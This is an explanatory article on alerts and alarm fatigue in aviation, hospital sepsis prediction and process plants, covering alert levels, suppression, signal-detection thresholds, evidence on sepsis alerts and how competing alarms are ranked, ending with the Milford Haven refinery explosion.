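# Alerts and warnings from AI systems in high-stakes work: priority, suppression and alarm fatigue

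## What an alert is and what AI systems do with it

An alert is a signal meant to draw a person's attention to a condition. Examples include the stall warning in an airliner, the tone of a heart monitor, and a message on a nurse's screen that a patient may be developing sepsis. Each interrupts whatever the person was doing, and the interruption is justified by a harm that the person can still prevent. Most knowledge about alerts comes from cockpits, hospital wards and the control rooms of process plants, where engineers and psychologists have studied them for decades. AI systems now raise alerts of their own, sort the alerts of older systems, and interrupt people to get a decision. The terms developed for older systems also fit these uses, with a few adjustments.

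*Alerts and Cues on the Flight Deck* (Berman, Kochan and colleagues, 2017), a NASA study of five airliner types, distinguishes alerts from cues, which are signals that carry information but were not designed to attract attention. The smell of smoke is a cue, and so is an unusual reading on a hydraulic gauge.

### From condition to response

An alert involves a series of steps, and it can fail at any of them. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), which gives guidance to aircraft makers, describes the early steps: a sensor detects a condition, and the system processes the reading, assigns a level of urgency and presents the result through some mix of lights, sounds, words or vibration. The last step is the person's response.

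One example is a hospital alert for sepsis, a dysregulated response of the body to infection. Sepsis kills about 11 million people a year, and treatment works better the earlier it starts. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how two emergency departments in San Diego connected a model called COMPOSER to the software where nurses keep patients' records.

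The first step in producing an alert is sensing the condition. COMPOSER has no sensor of its own and works from the electronic record, so it cannot take into account a blood pressure that nobody has entered, and it may treat a mistyped one as real. Other conditions have no sensor to detect them. In 1998, about 53 minutes out of New York, the crew of Swissair Flight 111 smelled something odd and attributed it to the air conditioning, but a fire was spreading above the ceiling at the front of the aircraft. About 13 minutes after the first smell, systems began to fail one after another, and the aircraft crashed into the sea off Nova Scotia. Berman and colleagues use the accident to illustrate hidden cabin fire, which gives pilots no alert or cue in its early stages.

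Next the model turns the data into an estimate of risk, and the estimate can be wrong. As a partial safeguard, the sepsis model COMPOSER is designed to label a case "indeterminate" when errors, missing values or an unfamiliar kind of patient make a prediction untrustworthy (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*). In aircraft, a single fault at this stage can also disable both a system and its alert, and the FAA tells designers to look for such faults.

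The next decision is how urgent the alert is. An alert rated too low waits unread while the patient gets worse, and one rated too high pulls someone away from a more pressing problem. In San Diego, the alert went to a nurse, who made part of this judgement by deciding whether the case warranted a call to the physician.

Another reason for choosing a nurse was that this kind of message appears only when someone has the patient's chart open. An emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at once and can easily miss it, whereas nurses open charts all the time. Spoken alerts have a different weakness, because they take time to deliver. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) describes a voice assistant for a person who monitors four drones. One version names every problem in full, in the order they arise, as typical alerting systems do. In one scene it runs out of time one word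 into its second alert, and the listener never learns that another drone is in trouble.

People may not respond to an alert even when the system presents it properly. Berman and colleagues note that pilots miss alerts because the signal is too weak, a light is outside their normal range of view, or they are already occupied with another problem. People may also notice an alert without understanding it. On an American Airlines flight in 2007, the first officer saw a light marked "ATSV Open", which refers to a valve in the engine's starting system, a few minutes before the engine fire warning came on. The crew did not know how to interpret it. In San Diego, the nurses closed about 5.9% of the sepsis alerts without acknowledging them, and for more than half they chose the reply that they would notify a doctor immediately. After that reply, a doctor still had to order the antibiotics before the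 patient could receive them.

### Warning, caution and advisory

Aviation has the most exact scale of urgency. FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131*, the US rule on crew alerts in large aircraft, in force since January 2011, has three levels:

- A **warning** is for a condition that requires immediate awareness and an immediate response.
- A **caution** is for a condition that requires immediate awareness and a response afterwards.
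- An **advisory** is for a condition that requires awareness and may require a response afterwards.

Warnings are red, and cautions are amber or yellow. Both must reach the crew through at least two senses, for example with a light and a sound. An advisory can be any colour except red or green, and one sense is normally enough because it should appear where pilots look periodically. Alerts about windshear and nearby terrain are among the most urgent warnings. A fault in an air-conditioning unit produces a caution.

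The scale measures how soon the crew must respond. A condition may threaten the whole flight and still leave the crew an hour to deal with it, so a designer has to judge urgency and severity separately. The terms also have different meanings in different fields. The San Diego message is called a "Best Practice Advisory", a term for prompts in the records software, but it needs a nurse's attention now and a doctor's action soon, which is closer to what a pilot would call a caution.

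### False, nuisance and missed alerts

A false alert reports a condition that is absent. On July 30, 1992, a Trans World Airlines L-1011 had just lifted its nose for takeoff from New York when its stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, came on even though the plane was not stalling. The first officer thought the plane was stalling and handed control to the captain, who put it back down with too little runway left to stop and steered it onto the grass. Fire destroyed the plane, but everyone on board escaped.

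A nuisance alert comes from a system that is working as designed, but it is of no use to the person in that situation. For example, if a crew decides to land with a non-standard flap setting, the ground proximity warning system will warn them about a configuration they chose on purpose, because its logic is based on the usual setting.

A missed alert is one that should have come and did not. An outside evaluation by Wong and colleagues, summarised in *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model, a predictor in use at hundreds of US hospitals. The model had a sensitivity of 33%, so about two in three patients with sepsis got no alert from it. Berman and colleagues count the absence of an alert as a missed alert only if a regulation requires one or the system was supposed to give one. By that standard, the fire on Swissair 111 was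 not a missed alert, because the aircraft had no alert for it.

AI blurs the line between false alerts and nuisance alerts. The FAA defines a false alert as one caused by a failure of the alerting system or its sensor. A sepsis model that gives a high score to a patient without sepsis has made a wrong estimate while working as built, so under the FAA's wording one could call the result a nuisance alert. It seems more useful to classify alerts by whether the condition is present, and so to call this one false, because the two kinds have different remedies. Better data or a better model reduces false alerts, while reducing nuisance alerts requires more knowledge of what the person is doing and already knows.

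### Inhibition, suppression and cancellation

Designers and pilots also keep alerts back on purpose. Berman and colleagues distinguish three cases.

*Inhibition* prevents a valid alert from appearing. As an aircraft accelerates through 80 knots on takeoff, for example, the system may withhold the caution light for an air-conditioning fault because it could distract the pilots. Pilots can also inhibit an alert by hand. A crew with an unusual flap setting can use a switch to stop the ground proximity warning before it starts.

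*Cancellation* is a normal part of responding to a valid alert. After the alert comes on, the pilot presses the master caution button to end it.

In the NASA definition, *suppression* applies to invalid alerts. Either the alerting logic withholds or withdraws an alert because it detects unreliable data, or the pilots silence an alert triggered by a malfunction. COMPOSER's "indeterminate" label closely resembles automatic suppression.

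Here "suppression" is used more broadly than in that definition, to mean any measure that keeps an alert, or its attention-getting part, from reaching the person, whether or not the alert is valid. Inhibition is one form of suppression. Demotion is a milder form that leaves the alert visible but less intrusive, for example as a line in a list. Aviation usage is not entirely consistent with the narrow sense either, since the FAA also refers to crews who "suppress" the attention-getting cues of valid warnings.

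### Three roles for AI

The first role is to raise alerts, as COMPOSER does. Older sepsis scores apply fixed thresholds to a handful of measurements, while a model like COMPOSER responds to patterns in many measurements over time. In San Diego it produced about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 for each nurse. The alert is also a forecast. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, Singla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report that COMPOSER's predictions preceded the first antibiotics by a median of 12.2 hours in intensive care and 2.1 hours in emergency departments. The alert is meant to give early notice, so a nurse who checks the patient may find nothing yet that confirms it. It is still fairly unclear how far such systems can be trusted. Singla and colleagues found only eight studies that met their criteria, most of the evidence came from old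 records, and they judged no study to have a low risk of bias.

In the second role, AI filters alerts that other systems have raised. A company's security tools may report thousands of suspicious logins, files and connections, and an AI triage system ranks them for a human analyst and closes some without showing them to anyone. "Smart alarms" do similar filtering in hospitals. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Education on Nursing Decision-Making in Intensive Care Units* gives the example of a brief fall in blood oxygen, which the software may ignore while the patient's circulation stays stable but escalates if the change persists. Filtering is a form of suppression in the wide sense, and it adds a way to miss a real problem, because the nurse may never hear an alert that the original monitor correctly raised.

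The third role is to ask a person to take over or to approve an action. Some cars drive themselves within set limits and alert the driver to take over when they approach one. A coding agent, an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a computer, may stop before a risky command and wait for permission. These alerts are about the AI system's own limits or its next action, so the person has to judge the system as well as the situation.

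One product can fill more than one role. The more concise drone assistant that Das and colleagues describe works out what the listener already knows, then chooses which problems to mention and how fully to describe them. It therefore raises alerts and filters them in the same step.

### Compliance and reliance

People respond to an alerting system in two ways, which Meyer named compliance and reliance in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, define compliance as the tendency to perform the action that an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from action as long as no alert comes. For example, a nurse complies by calling the doctor after a sepsis alert, and relies on the system by skipping an extra check on a patient because the screen has shown no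 alert.

| | Hazard present | No hazard |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | Correct alert. A person who complies can prevent the harm. | False alert. A person who complies loses time or causes harm. |
| **Silence** | Missed alert. A person who relies does not look, and the hazard goes unnoticed. | Correct silence. A person who relies keeps full attention on the task. |

Research on driver warnings, such as *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, calls the two errors in the table a false alarm and a miss. Nuisance alerts count as correct alerts because the condition they report is real. A system that tires its users with nuisance alerts can therefore look faultless in the table.

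Neither response is good or bad in itself. In 2012 the crew of an Airbus A330 out of London Gatwick received repeated smoke warnings from a cargo hold. They discharged the extinguishers, returned to the airport and evacuated the aircraft, and two passengers were seriously injured on the way out. The warnings were false, but it is hard to fault the crew, because a person who receives a warning has to guess whether it is true.

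The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that report a real condition. For the Epic model it was 12%. With a sensitivity of 33%, this means that for every 100 patients with sepsis, the model would raise about 275 alerts, of which 33 would be correct and 242 false, and it would miss the other 67 patients.

Both terms describe only behaviour. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* stresses that they imply no particular psychological cause, such as trust. A nurse who calls the doctor after every alert because hospital policy requires it is complying, even if she privately thinks the model is useless.

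Relying on an AI system's silence matters more in the third role, because the system keeps acting while it is silent. A sepsis predictor that gives no alert does nothing to the patient, and staff can still notice the illness themselves. But a self-driving car that gives no alert keeps steering, and a coding agent that doesn't stop for permission keeps running commands, so a person who relies on their silence also accepts whatever they do in the meantime.

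## When an alert is worth raising

An alerting system rarely has conclusive evidence of whether a hazard is present. It has measurements that are more common when the hazard is present than when it isn't, and it has to use them to determine whether to raise an alert. Patients with sepsis, for example, tend to have a fast pulse and a high white-cell count, but so do many patients who are only recovering from an operation. A rule that uses these signs to detect sepsis will therefore also flag some of the recovering patients.

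Signal detection theory is the standard way to analyse when an alert is worth raising. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, which deals with cockpit alerts about conflicting air traffic, uses the theory to consider separately how well a system can tell events from non-events and where it sets its alert threshold. The threshold determines how the system's errors divide between misses and false alerts.

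*Sensitivity* is the share of cases with a condition that produce an alert, and *specificity* is the share of cases without it that produce none. Suppose a model scores every patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and a hospital lowers the alert threshold from 60 to 20. The model now flags more of the patients with sepsis, so sensitivity rises, but it also flags more of those without it, so specificity falls. Moving the threshold to reduce missed cases therefore increases false alarms, and vice versa.

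Researchers often use one number, the area under the curve (AUC), to summarise how well a model discriminates. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a model with a high AUC can still produce a very large number of false alerts.

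### Setting the threshold

The best threshold depends on what the two errors cost. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is present, *B* the loss that a timely response averts, and *C* the cost of a needless interruption. Compared with staying silent, an alert gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*. Its expected value is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

and this is positive when

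*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If responding to a real case averts a loss (*B*) of 1,000 and a needless interruption causes a loss (*C*) of 10, the probability threshold for raising an alert is 10/1,010, or about 1%. The units could be dollars or minutes of staff time, since only the ratio matters. At this ratio, it is worth interrupting someone needlessly up to 100 times to catch one real case.

The 1% applies to the least certain alert that is still worth raising. Most alerts will score higher, so the system's overall positive predictive value should be well above 1%.

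*B* is easy to overestimate because it measures the difference the alert makes, which can be much smaller than the harm the hazard would do. If nobody can do anything about the hazard, *B* is zero however terrible the outcome. It is also zero if the person already knows what the alert would tell them, as with the pilots who get a ground proximity warning about a flap setting they chose. A doctor who has already ordered antibiotics gains nothing from even a correct sepsis alert.

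### Rare conditions and unbelievable alerts

Even a fairly accurate model produces mostly false alerts when the condition is rare. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 patients, of whom 2% have the condition, with a model that has 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity. The model flags 160 of the 200 patients who have the condition. It also flags 1,470 of the other 9,800, so only about 10% of its alerts are real. Raising the specificity to 95% increases that share to about 25%. If only 0.1% of patients have the condition, fewer than 2% of the improved model's alerts are real.

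| Per 10,000 patients | 2% have the condition, 85% specificity | 2% have the condition, 95% specificity | 0.1% have the condition, 95% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 160 | 160 | 8 |
| Missed cases | 40 | 40 | 2 |
| False alerts | 1,470 | 490 | about 500 |
| Positive predictive value | about 10% | about 25% | about 1.6% |

A model with a positive predictive value of 10% can still be worth using. With the costs assumed above, the 160 true alerts are worth 160,000 and the 1,470 false ones cost 14,700. Suppose the hospital raised the threshold, which increased specificity to 95% but reduced sensitivity to 60%. It would save 9,800 by avoiding 980 false alerts but lose 40,000 by missing 40 more patients, so it would be worse off even though a larger share of its alerts would be correct.

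The more severe the hazard, the lower the threshold should be. If *B* is 100,000 and *C* is still 10, the threshold is about 0.01%, and up to 10,000 false alerts are justified for each real one. When a severe hazard is also rare, nearly every alert about it will be false, so people have the least reason to believe the alerts that are most dangerous to ignore. In experiments, people tend to respond slowly to an alarm, or not at all, when fewer than half of its alerts are real.

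A *C* of 10 is probably too low because it counts only the interruption. A false alert can also make people less likely to respond to later ones. Suppose each false alert lowers the chance of a response to later alerts by a tenth of a percentage point, and 20 more real cases will arise while the effect lasts. The expected loss is 0.001 × 20 × 1,000 = 20. Adding this to the 10 gives a *C* of 30 and raises the threshold from 1% to about 3%.

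These numbers are only illustrative, but the form of the correction matters more than its size. The added harm is proportional to *B*, because ignoring a later alert does more harm when the hazard is worse. If the later cases are as severe as the present one, the threshold in this example never drops below about 2%, however large *B* becomes, whereas the simple formula would let it fall towards zero. The added harm may also come from the same nurse ignoring a different system's alerts, so a designer who tunes one alert in isolation is likely to leave it out.

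### Alarms that show how likely the hazard is

A yes-or-no alert looks the same whether the score is barely over the threshold or far above it. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) studied an alternative, the likelihood alarm display, which shows how probable the hazard is. While doing a tracking task as their main job, participants also judged whether four displayed numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. A simulated monitoring system indicated how likely a signal was.

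Sorkin and colleagues concluded that automated monitoring can improve performance on both a tracking task and a numerical side task. Likelihood displays could help people divide their attention, people could use the information in their decisions, and the displays did not necessarily add to the load on attention. This is encouraging, but it only shows what such displays can do in a laboratory, and the tasks were very different from work on a hospital ward.

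People may ignore any alert labelled "unlikely", including the occasional real one. This is partly the purpose of the display, which should shift responses from improbable alerts to probable ones. But under the threshold rule, a 3% chance can be well worth acting on if the hazard is severe enough. If the display shows only the likelihood, the person has to judge the severity, and a busy person may not do so.

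One alternative is to let people check an ordinary alarm against the raw data before they respond. In experiments, this makes people less likely to disregard alarms, but checking takes time and attention away from their other work.

Graded alerts have a further advantage that follows from the rule. Different responses have different costs, so each can have its own threshold. Suppose that a glance at the chart costs 2 and a call to a physician costs 50. If either would avert a loss of 1,000, the glance is worth asking for at a probability of 0.2% and the call at about 5%. (A glance will sometimes fail to reveal the problem, which makes its *B* smaller and its threshold somewhat higher.)

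Both the rule and the graded display need scores that work as probabilities. About 10% of the patients a model scores at 10% risk should turn out to have the condition. Otherwise a hospital has to use its own records to find out which score corresponds to its threshold.

### How accurate sepsis alerts are

Sepsis prediction is a good test of this theory because sepsis is severe and fairly rare, and a hospital can act on it. The low figures given earlier for the Epic Sepsis Model come from Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They reviewed 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model had an AUC of 0.63 and raised alerts in 18% of stays.

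A patient picked at random had a 7% chance of sepsis, and a patient with an alert had a 12% chance, so an alert less than doubled the probability. Alerts were also often for patients whom doctors were already treating. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, which is 2.6% of the 6,971 stays with an alert. If the alert could have helped only these patients, that share is above the 1% threshold in the illustration above but below the 3% one, so whether the alert was worth having would depend on how much each false alert harmed later responses. This is a rough calculation, since an alert might also have sped up treatment that counted as timely.

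Epic had reported much better results. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to different definitions of sepsis and its onset; Epic's relied on billing codes. The first model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a high score could partly reflect what the doctor already suspected.

Epic released a second version of that model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and each hospital can tune it on its own records. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

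The largest evaluation of the new model is by Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They collected the model's live scores for 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems and chose the threshold for each system that would catch 60% of sepsis cases. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The positive predictive value ranged from 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the old model at the same sensitivity.

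The new model is clearly better, and its results also show the effect of base rates. It discriminated best at MetroHealth in Cleveland, with an AUC of 0.92 and a specificity of 96%, yet only 20% of its alerts there were correct. At Oregon Health & Science University, 26% were correct despite a lower specificity of 88%, because sepsis was more than three times as common among the patients there.

The score threshold that caught 60% of cases also varied, from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could end up with far more alerts, or far more missed patients, than it intended. The model also can't make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria before a blood count was available, and Wong and colleagues left them out of the analysis. An alert that catches 60% of the remaining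 cases catches only about 42% of all cases.

The alert burden looks heavier when one counts alerts instead of patients. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and a patient's score may stay above the threshold for hours. If every alert is counted, staff would face 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Suppressing repeats for eight hours reduced the volume substantially but could not make the remaining alerts more accurate. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found a similar gap at another site, where 14.5% of the flagged patients developed sepsis but about 4% of the individual predictions above the threshold were right, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. Because each interruption burdens staff, the figure for individual predictions is closer to the one the threshold rule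 requires, unless the software shows each patient's alert only once.

Even these figures could make the alerts look somewhat more accurate than they are. The 2026 study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt those orders and so help the patient meet the definition, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the new model came in, which suggests that this effect was small. They did not measure whether patients' outcomes improved.

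### Whether sepsis alerts help patients

Accuracy gives little information about *B*, and most research measures only accuracy. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts and found only three that reported what happened to care or to patients.

The largest randomised trial, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024), tested a simple rule with no machine learning on 60,055 patients at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. The software raised an alert when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. At first it recorded the alerts silently, and then wards switched to visible alerts at different times, in a random order (a stepped-wedge design). After adjustment, the risk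 of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). Staff were also about twice as likely to order intravenous fluids within 12 hours of an alert with visible alerts.

That is the best evidence that a sepsis alert can save lives, but the result depends heavily on the statistical adjustment. Critical Care Reviews, which publishes appraisals of trials, notes that the death rates before adjustment were almost the same, at 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without. Some adjustment was necessary because the trial ran through the COVID-19 pandemic and wards switched to visible alerts over time. In the visible-alert group, 11.8% of patients had COVID-19 on admission, against 5.2% in the other group. But a different adjustment might have given a different result. More patients in the visible-alert group also started dialysis or caught *Clostridioides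 difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotics. If the alerts caused some of this, false alerts can harm patients as well as waste nurses' time.

Randomised evidence on machine-learning alerts is thinner and more mixed. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) describes a stepped-wedge trial in four children's emergency departments. The models were designed to identify children at high risk of septic shock who did not yet have it, and they seldom raised an alert. Among 1,331 children with suspected sepsis, 39.0% received antibiotics and fluids within an hour with the alerts on, and 38.9% with them off. The alerts made no detectable difference to how many children went into shock, although the confidence intervals were wide enough to include a substantial effect in either direction. Staff found the system valuable and unobtrusive, and the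 departments kept using it, even though the trial did not show that it benefited patients.

Trials in adults have shown faster treatment with alerts. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes one in a Thai hospital where a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, though the median wait fell by only four minutes. Another trial combined a sepsis flag with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The pharmacist may have mattered as much as the flag, because pharmacists can help get the drug to the patient. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* lists a randomised study by Shimabukuro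 and colleagues that found lower mortality with machine-learning monitoring.

*The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) pooled seven randomised studies of sepsis alerts of any type and found an odds ratio for death of 0.84. The confidence interval ran from 0.60 to 1.18, so the data are consistent with both a large benefit and a modest harm. Patients got antibiotics about five minutes sooner on average. The search ended in June 2024, before the Saudi trial came out. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a review that also included non-randomised studies, found a relative risk of death of 0.81 across 18 studies (interval 0.71 to 0.91). The two estimates are close, and the second is more precise mostly because it includes studies with weaker designs.

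Some of the most widely cited results come from non-randomised studies. One concerns TREWS, a Johns Hopkins University system that monitored about 590,000 patients in five hospitals. According to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*, staff evaluated almost 90% of TREWS alerts, while reported response rates for most systems are between 6% and 45%. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not.

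Every patient in that comparison had an alert, so it measures the difference between quick and slow responses, not the effect of the alert itself. Doctors may respond more slowly to patients with confusing symptoms or several other illnesses, who could be more likely to die anyway. Statistical adjustment can account for some of these differences between patients, but probably not all of them. The system has nevertheless moved into regular use, and HospiMedica's *FDA-Cleared AI System Detects Sepsis Earlier and Reduces Mortality* (2026) reported in May that US regulators had cleared it.

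*Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* reports that after COMPOSER, the San Diego model, began alerting nurses, the rate of death from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points and the share of patients who received the full recommended treatment rose by 5 points. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospitals during the same period could account for part of the fall in deaths.

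Interruptions may also be unnecessary. At Lausanne University Hospital, an algorithm classifies patients' records every six hours and feeds dashboards about the quality of care, alongside a standard treatment pathway. *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection* reports that mortality among patients the algorithm flagged fell in wards with this programme but not in control wards. Because the pathway and the dashboards were introduced together, the study can't separate their effects. But if such a programme works about as well as bedside alerts, it avoids much of *C*.

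If alerts often change treatment times by only a few minutes, this is probably because doctors already suspect sepsis in many of the patients the model flags. Alerts may be more useful for patients who are about to miss treatment. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* tested this by paging clinicians about patients with suspected sepsis who were at risk of not getting the recommended care within three hours. The trial randomly assigned 1,377 such patients to have their clinicians paged or not. In the paging group, 22.7% of patients received complete care, compared with 17.1% of the others. Mortality was 8.4% with paging and 8.3% without, but with fewer than 60 deaths in each group, the trial could easily have missed a worthwhile reduction.

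## Ranking alerts that compete for attention

The threshold rule applies to one alert at a time. Three alerts may each be worth raising under this rule, but a person can respond to only one first, so a system that can raise several alerts at once also needs a way to rank them.

### Urgency and severity

Urgency is how soon a person must know about a condition and act on it. Severity is how bad the outcome will be if nobody acts. The two often go together, as in an engine fire, but not always. Suppose a hospital doctor gets two messages at once. One reports that a diabetic patient's blood sugar is slightly too low, and the other that another patient's scan shows a probable lung cancer. The cancer is much more likely to kill, but its treatment will start in days or weeks, so five minutes make no difference. The doctor should deal with the blood sugar first because it can get worse quickly,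 even though it will probably do no lasting harm if someone brings the patient a sweet drink soon.

The order should depend on what it costs to wait. Suppose alert 1 takes *t*₁ minutes to deal with, and the expected harm grows by *h*₁ for every minute it waits. Alert 2 has the corresponding values *t*₂ and *h*₂. Dealing with alert 1 first makes alert 2 wait for *t*₁ minutes, which costs *h*₂*t*₁, while the opposite order costs *h*₁*t*₂. Alert 1 should therefore come first if

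*h*₁ / *t*₁ > *h*₂ / *t*₂.

Severity matters here only if waiting makes the harm greater or more likely, and a quick task can deserve to go first even when its harm grows more slowly. If one problem costs 10 a minute and takes one minute to fix, and another costs 30 a minute and takes ten, starting with the first costs 30 and starting with the second costs 100. (The formula assumes that harm grows steadily. If it arrives all at once at a deadline, the person should look for an order that meets both deadlines.)

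Severity matters more for what happens to an alert that has to wait. If a cancer alert drops off the screen while the doctor is busy, the patient may die. A severe but slow condition can therefore rank low in the queue only if the system makes sure that someone eventually sees the alert.

### Three ranking schemes

In aviation, FAA guidance ranks alerts by urgency alone, with time-critical warnings first, followed by other warnings, cautions and advisories. Time-critical warnings include those for windshear and for being too close to the ground. Other warnings may start with a general light and tone that prompt pilots to look at a message elsewhere, but in a time-critical situation that could take too long. Each time-critical warning therefore has its own voice message or tone and its own display directly in front of each pilot.

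A manufacturer may also need to rank alerts within a level, or raise an alert to a higher level in some phases of flight. The FAA asks for written reasons for the ranking, and for tests or analyses showing that any delay to the lower-ranked alerts does not reduce safety.

Medical devices such as heart monitors and ventilators follow IEC 60601-1-8, an international standard for alarms. It ranks alarms by how serious the harm could be if nobody responds and how quickly that harm could develop. "Immediate" harm can develop before a person would usually have time to correct the problem, "prompt" harm usually leaves enough time, and "delayed" harm develops later still.

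| Possible result if nobody responds | Immediate | Prompt | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low or no alarm |

Process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, use a similar grid. The American standard ISA-18.2, the international standard IEC 62682 and the British industry guide EEMUA 191 all base an alarm's priority on the consequence of not responding and the time the operator has to respond. Each plant defines its own categories of consequence, which can include a lost batch of product as well as an injury.

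Plant practice also limits the total number of alarms. An average of about one alarm every ten minutes per operator is generally considered acceptable, and more than ten in ten minutes counts as an alarm flood. A common target for the mix of priorities is about 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high. Unlike the rules that aviation and medicine use to rank alerts, the rate limits are meant to keep operators from falling behind, which can happen even when every alarm has the right priority.

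The schemes can rank the same two conditions differently. Suppose one fault could kill someone in several hours and another could cause a reversible injury in the same time. If people need to know about both equally soon, aviation's rule gives both faults the same level, while the medical grid ranks the first as medium and the second as low. The medical grid is safer if people tend to forget low-priority alerts, but it ranks some slow problems above faster ones.

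None of the three includes the probability that an alert is correct in its basic ranking. Leaving it out was reasonable for sensors that are nearly always right, but it works poorly for AI predictions. A sepsis alert with a 5% chance of being right has the same severity and urgency as one with a 60% chance, but a nurse who can see only one patient now should usually respond to the second.

### When several alerts arrive together

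Under the FAA's guidance, a system should present one alert sound at a time, because two voices at once can make both unintelligible. It should normally let each sound finish before the next begins, but a more urgent alert must interrupt if waiting would make the crew's response too late. Once the urgent alert has finished, the system may repeat the interrupted one if its condition still exists. If both alerts require immediate awareness and the interrupted one affects safety, the crew must have another effective way to learn about it, such as a message on a display.

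Several visual messages can appear together, so the display mainly needs to keep them in order. The crew must be able to tell which alert in a category is newest or most urgent, for example by its position at the top of the group. If the alerts don't all fit on the screen, the display should show how many are hidden and how urgent they are.

The FAA also distinguishes two ways to merge related alerts into one message. An *umbrella message* replaces alerts that share a cause. For example, when an engine shuts down, its generator and hydraulic pump stop too, and a single message about the engine can replace the separate ones. A *collector message*, such as "doors" when several doors are open, replaces related alerts that have no common cause. It is especially useful when a combination of faults needs a different response from each fault alone. For example, the procedure for losing two hydraulic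 systems, which supply the pressure that moves the flight controls, differs from the procedure for losing one. In such cases, the alerting system should hold back the individual messages so that the crew doesn't follow the wrong checklist.

A hypothetical example shows how these rules work together. An airliner is descending near a hill when one hydraulic system fails and triggers an alert. Two more alerts follow within seconds.

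| Time | Event | What the pilots hear | What the pilots see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Left hydraulic system fails | A caution tone starts | An amber message about the left system |
| 1 s | Ground is dangerously close | The tone stops and a voice says "pull up" | Red "PULL UP" in front of each pilot; the amber message stays |
| 4 s | Right hydraulic system fails | The voice continues, with no new sound | One message about the loss of two systems replaces the separate ones |
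| 20 s | The aircraft is clear of the hill | The voice stops and the tone for the hydraulic message plays | The red text disappears and the hydraulic message stays |

The pilots hear about the second hydraulic failure 16 seconds late. The delay is probably worthwhile, because they couldn't work through a checklist while climbing away from the hill. But losing two systems might make the aircraft harder to control during the climb, so the message has to stay visible throughout. The combined failure may need a higher alert level than either failure alone, in which case the tone at 20 seconds would be the warning tone.

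Merging alerts also carries a risk, because the system may misidentify the cause. If the generator has an unrelated fault, a combined message about the engine could hide it, and the crew might expect the generator to work again after they restart the engine.

### The Milford Haven explosion

The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 is a standard example of an alarm flood. During a thunderstorm, lightning ignited vapour that had escaped from safety valves on the column where the refinery separated crude oil. The disturbance spread to other equipment, including the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the operators didn't know that a valve at the outlet of one of the cracker's columns had stuck shut. Liquid built up in the plant as a result, and about five hours after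 the lightning, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

The explosion injured 26 people, destroyed the cracker and damaged property two miles away. The fires burned for two days. Courts later fined the operating companies almost £200,000, according to Process Engineering's *Lightning strike leads to fines* (2000).

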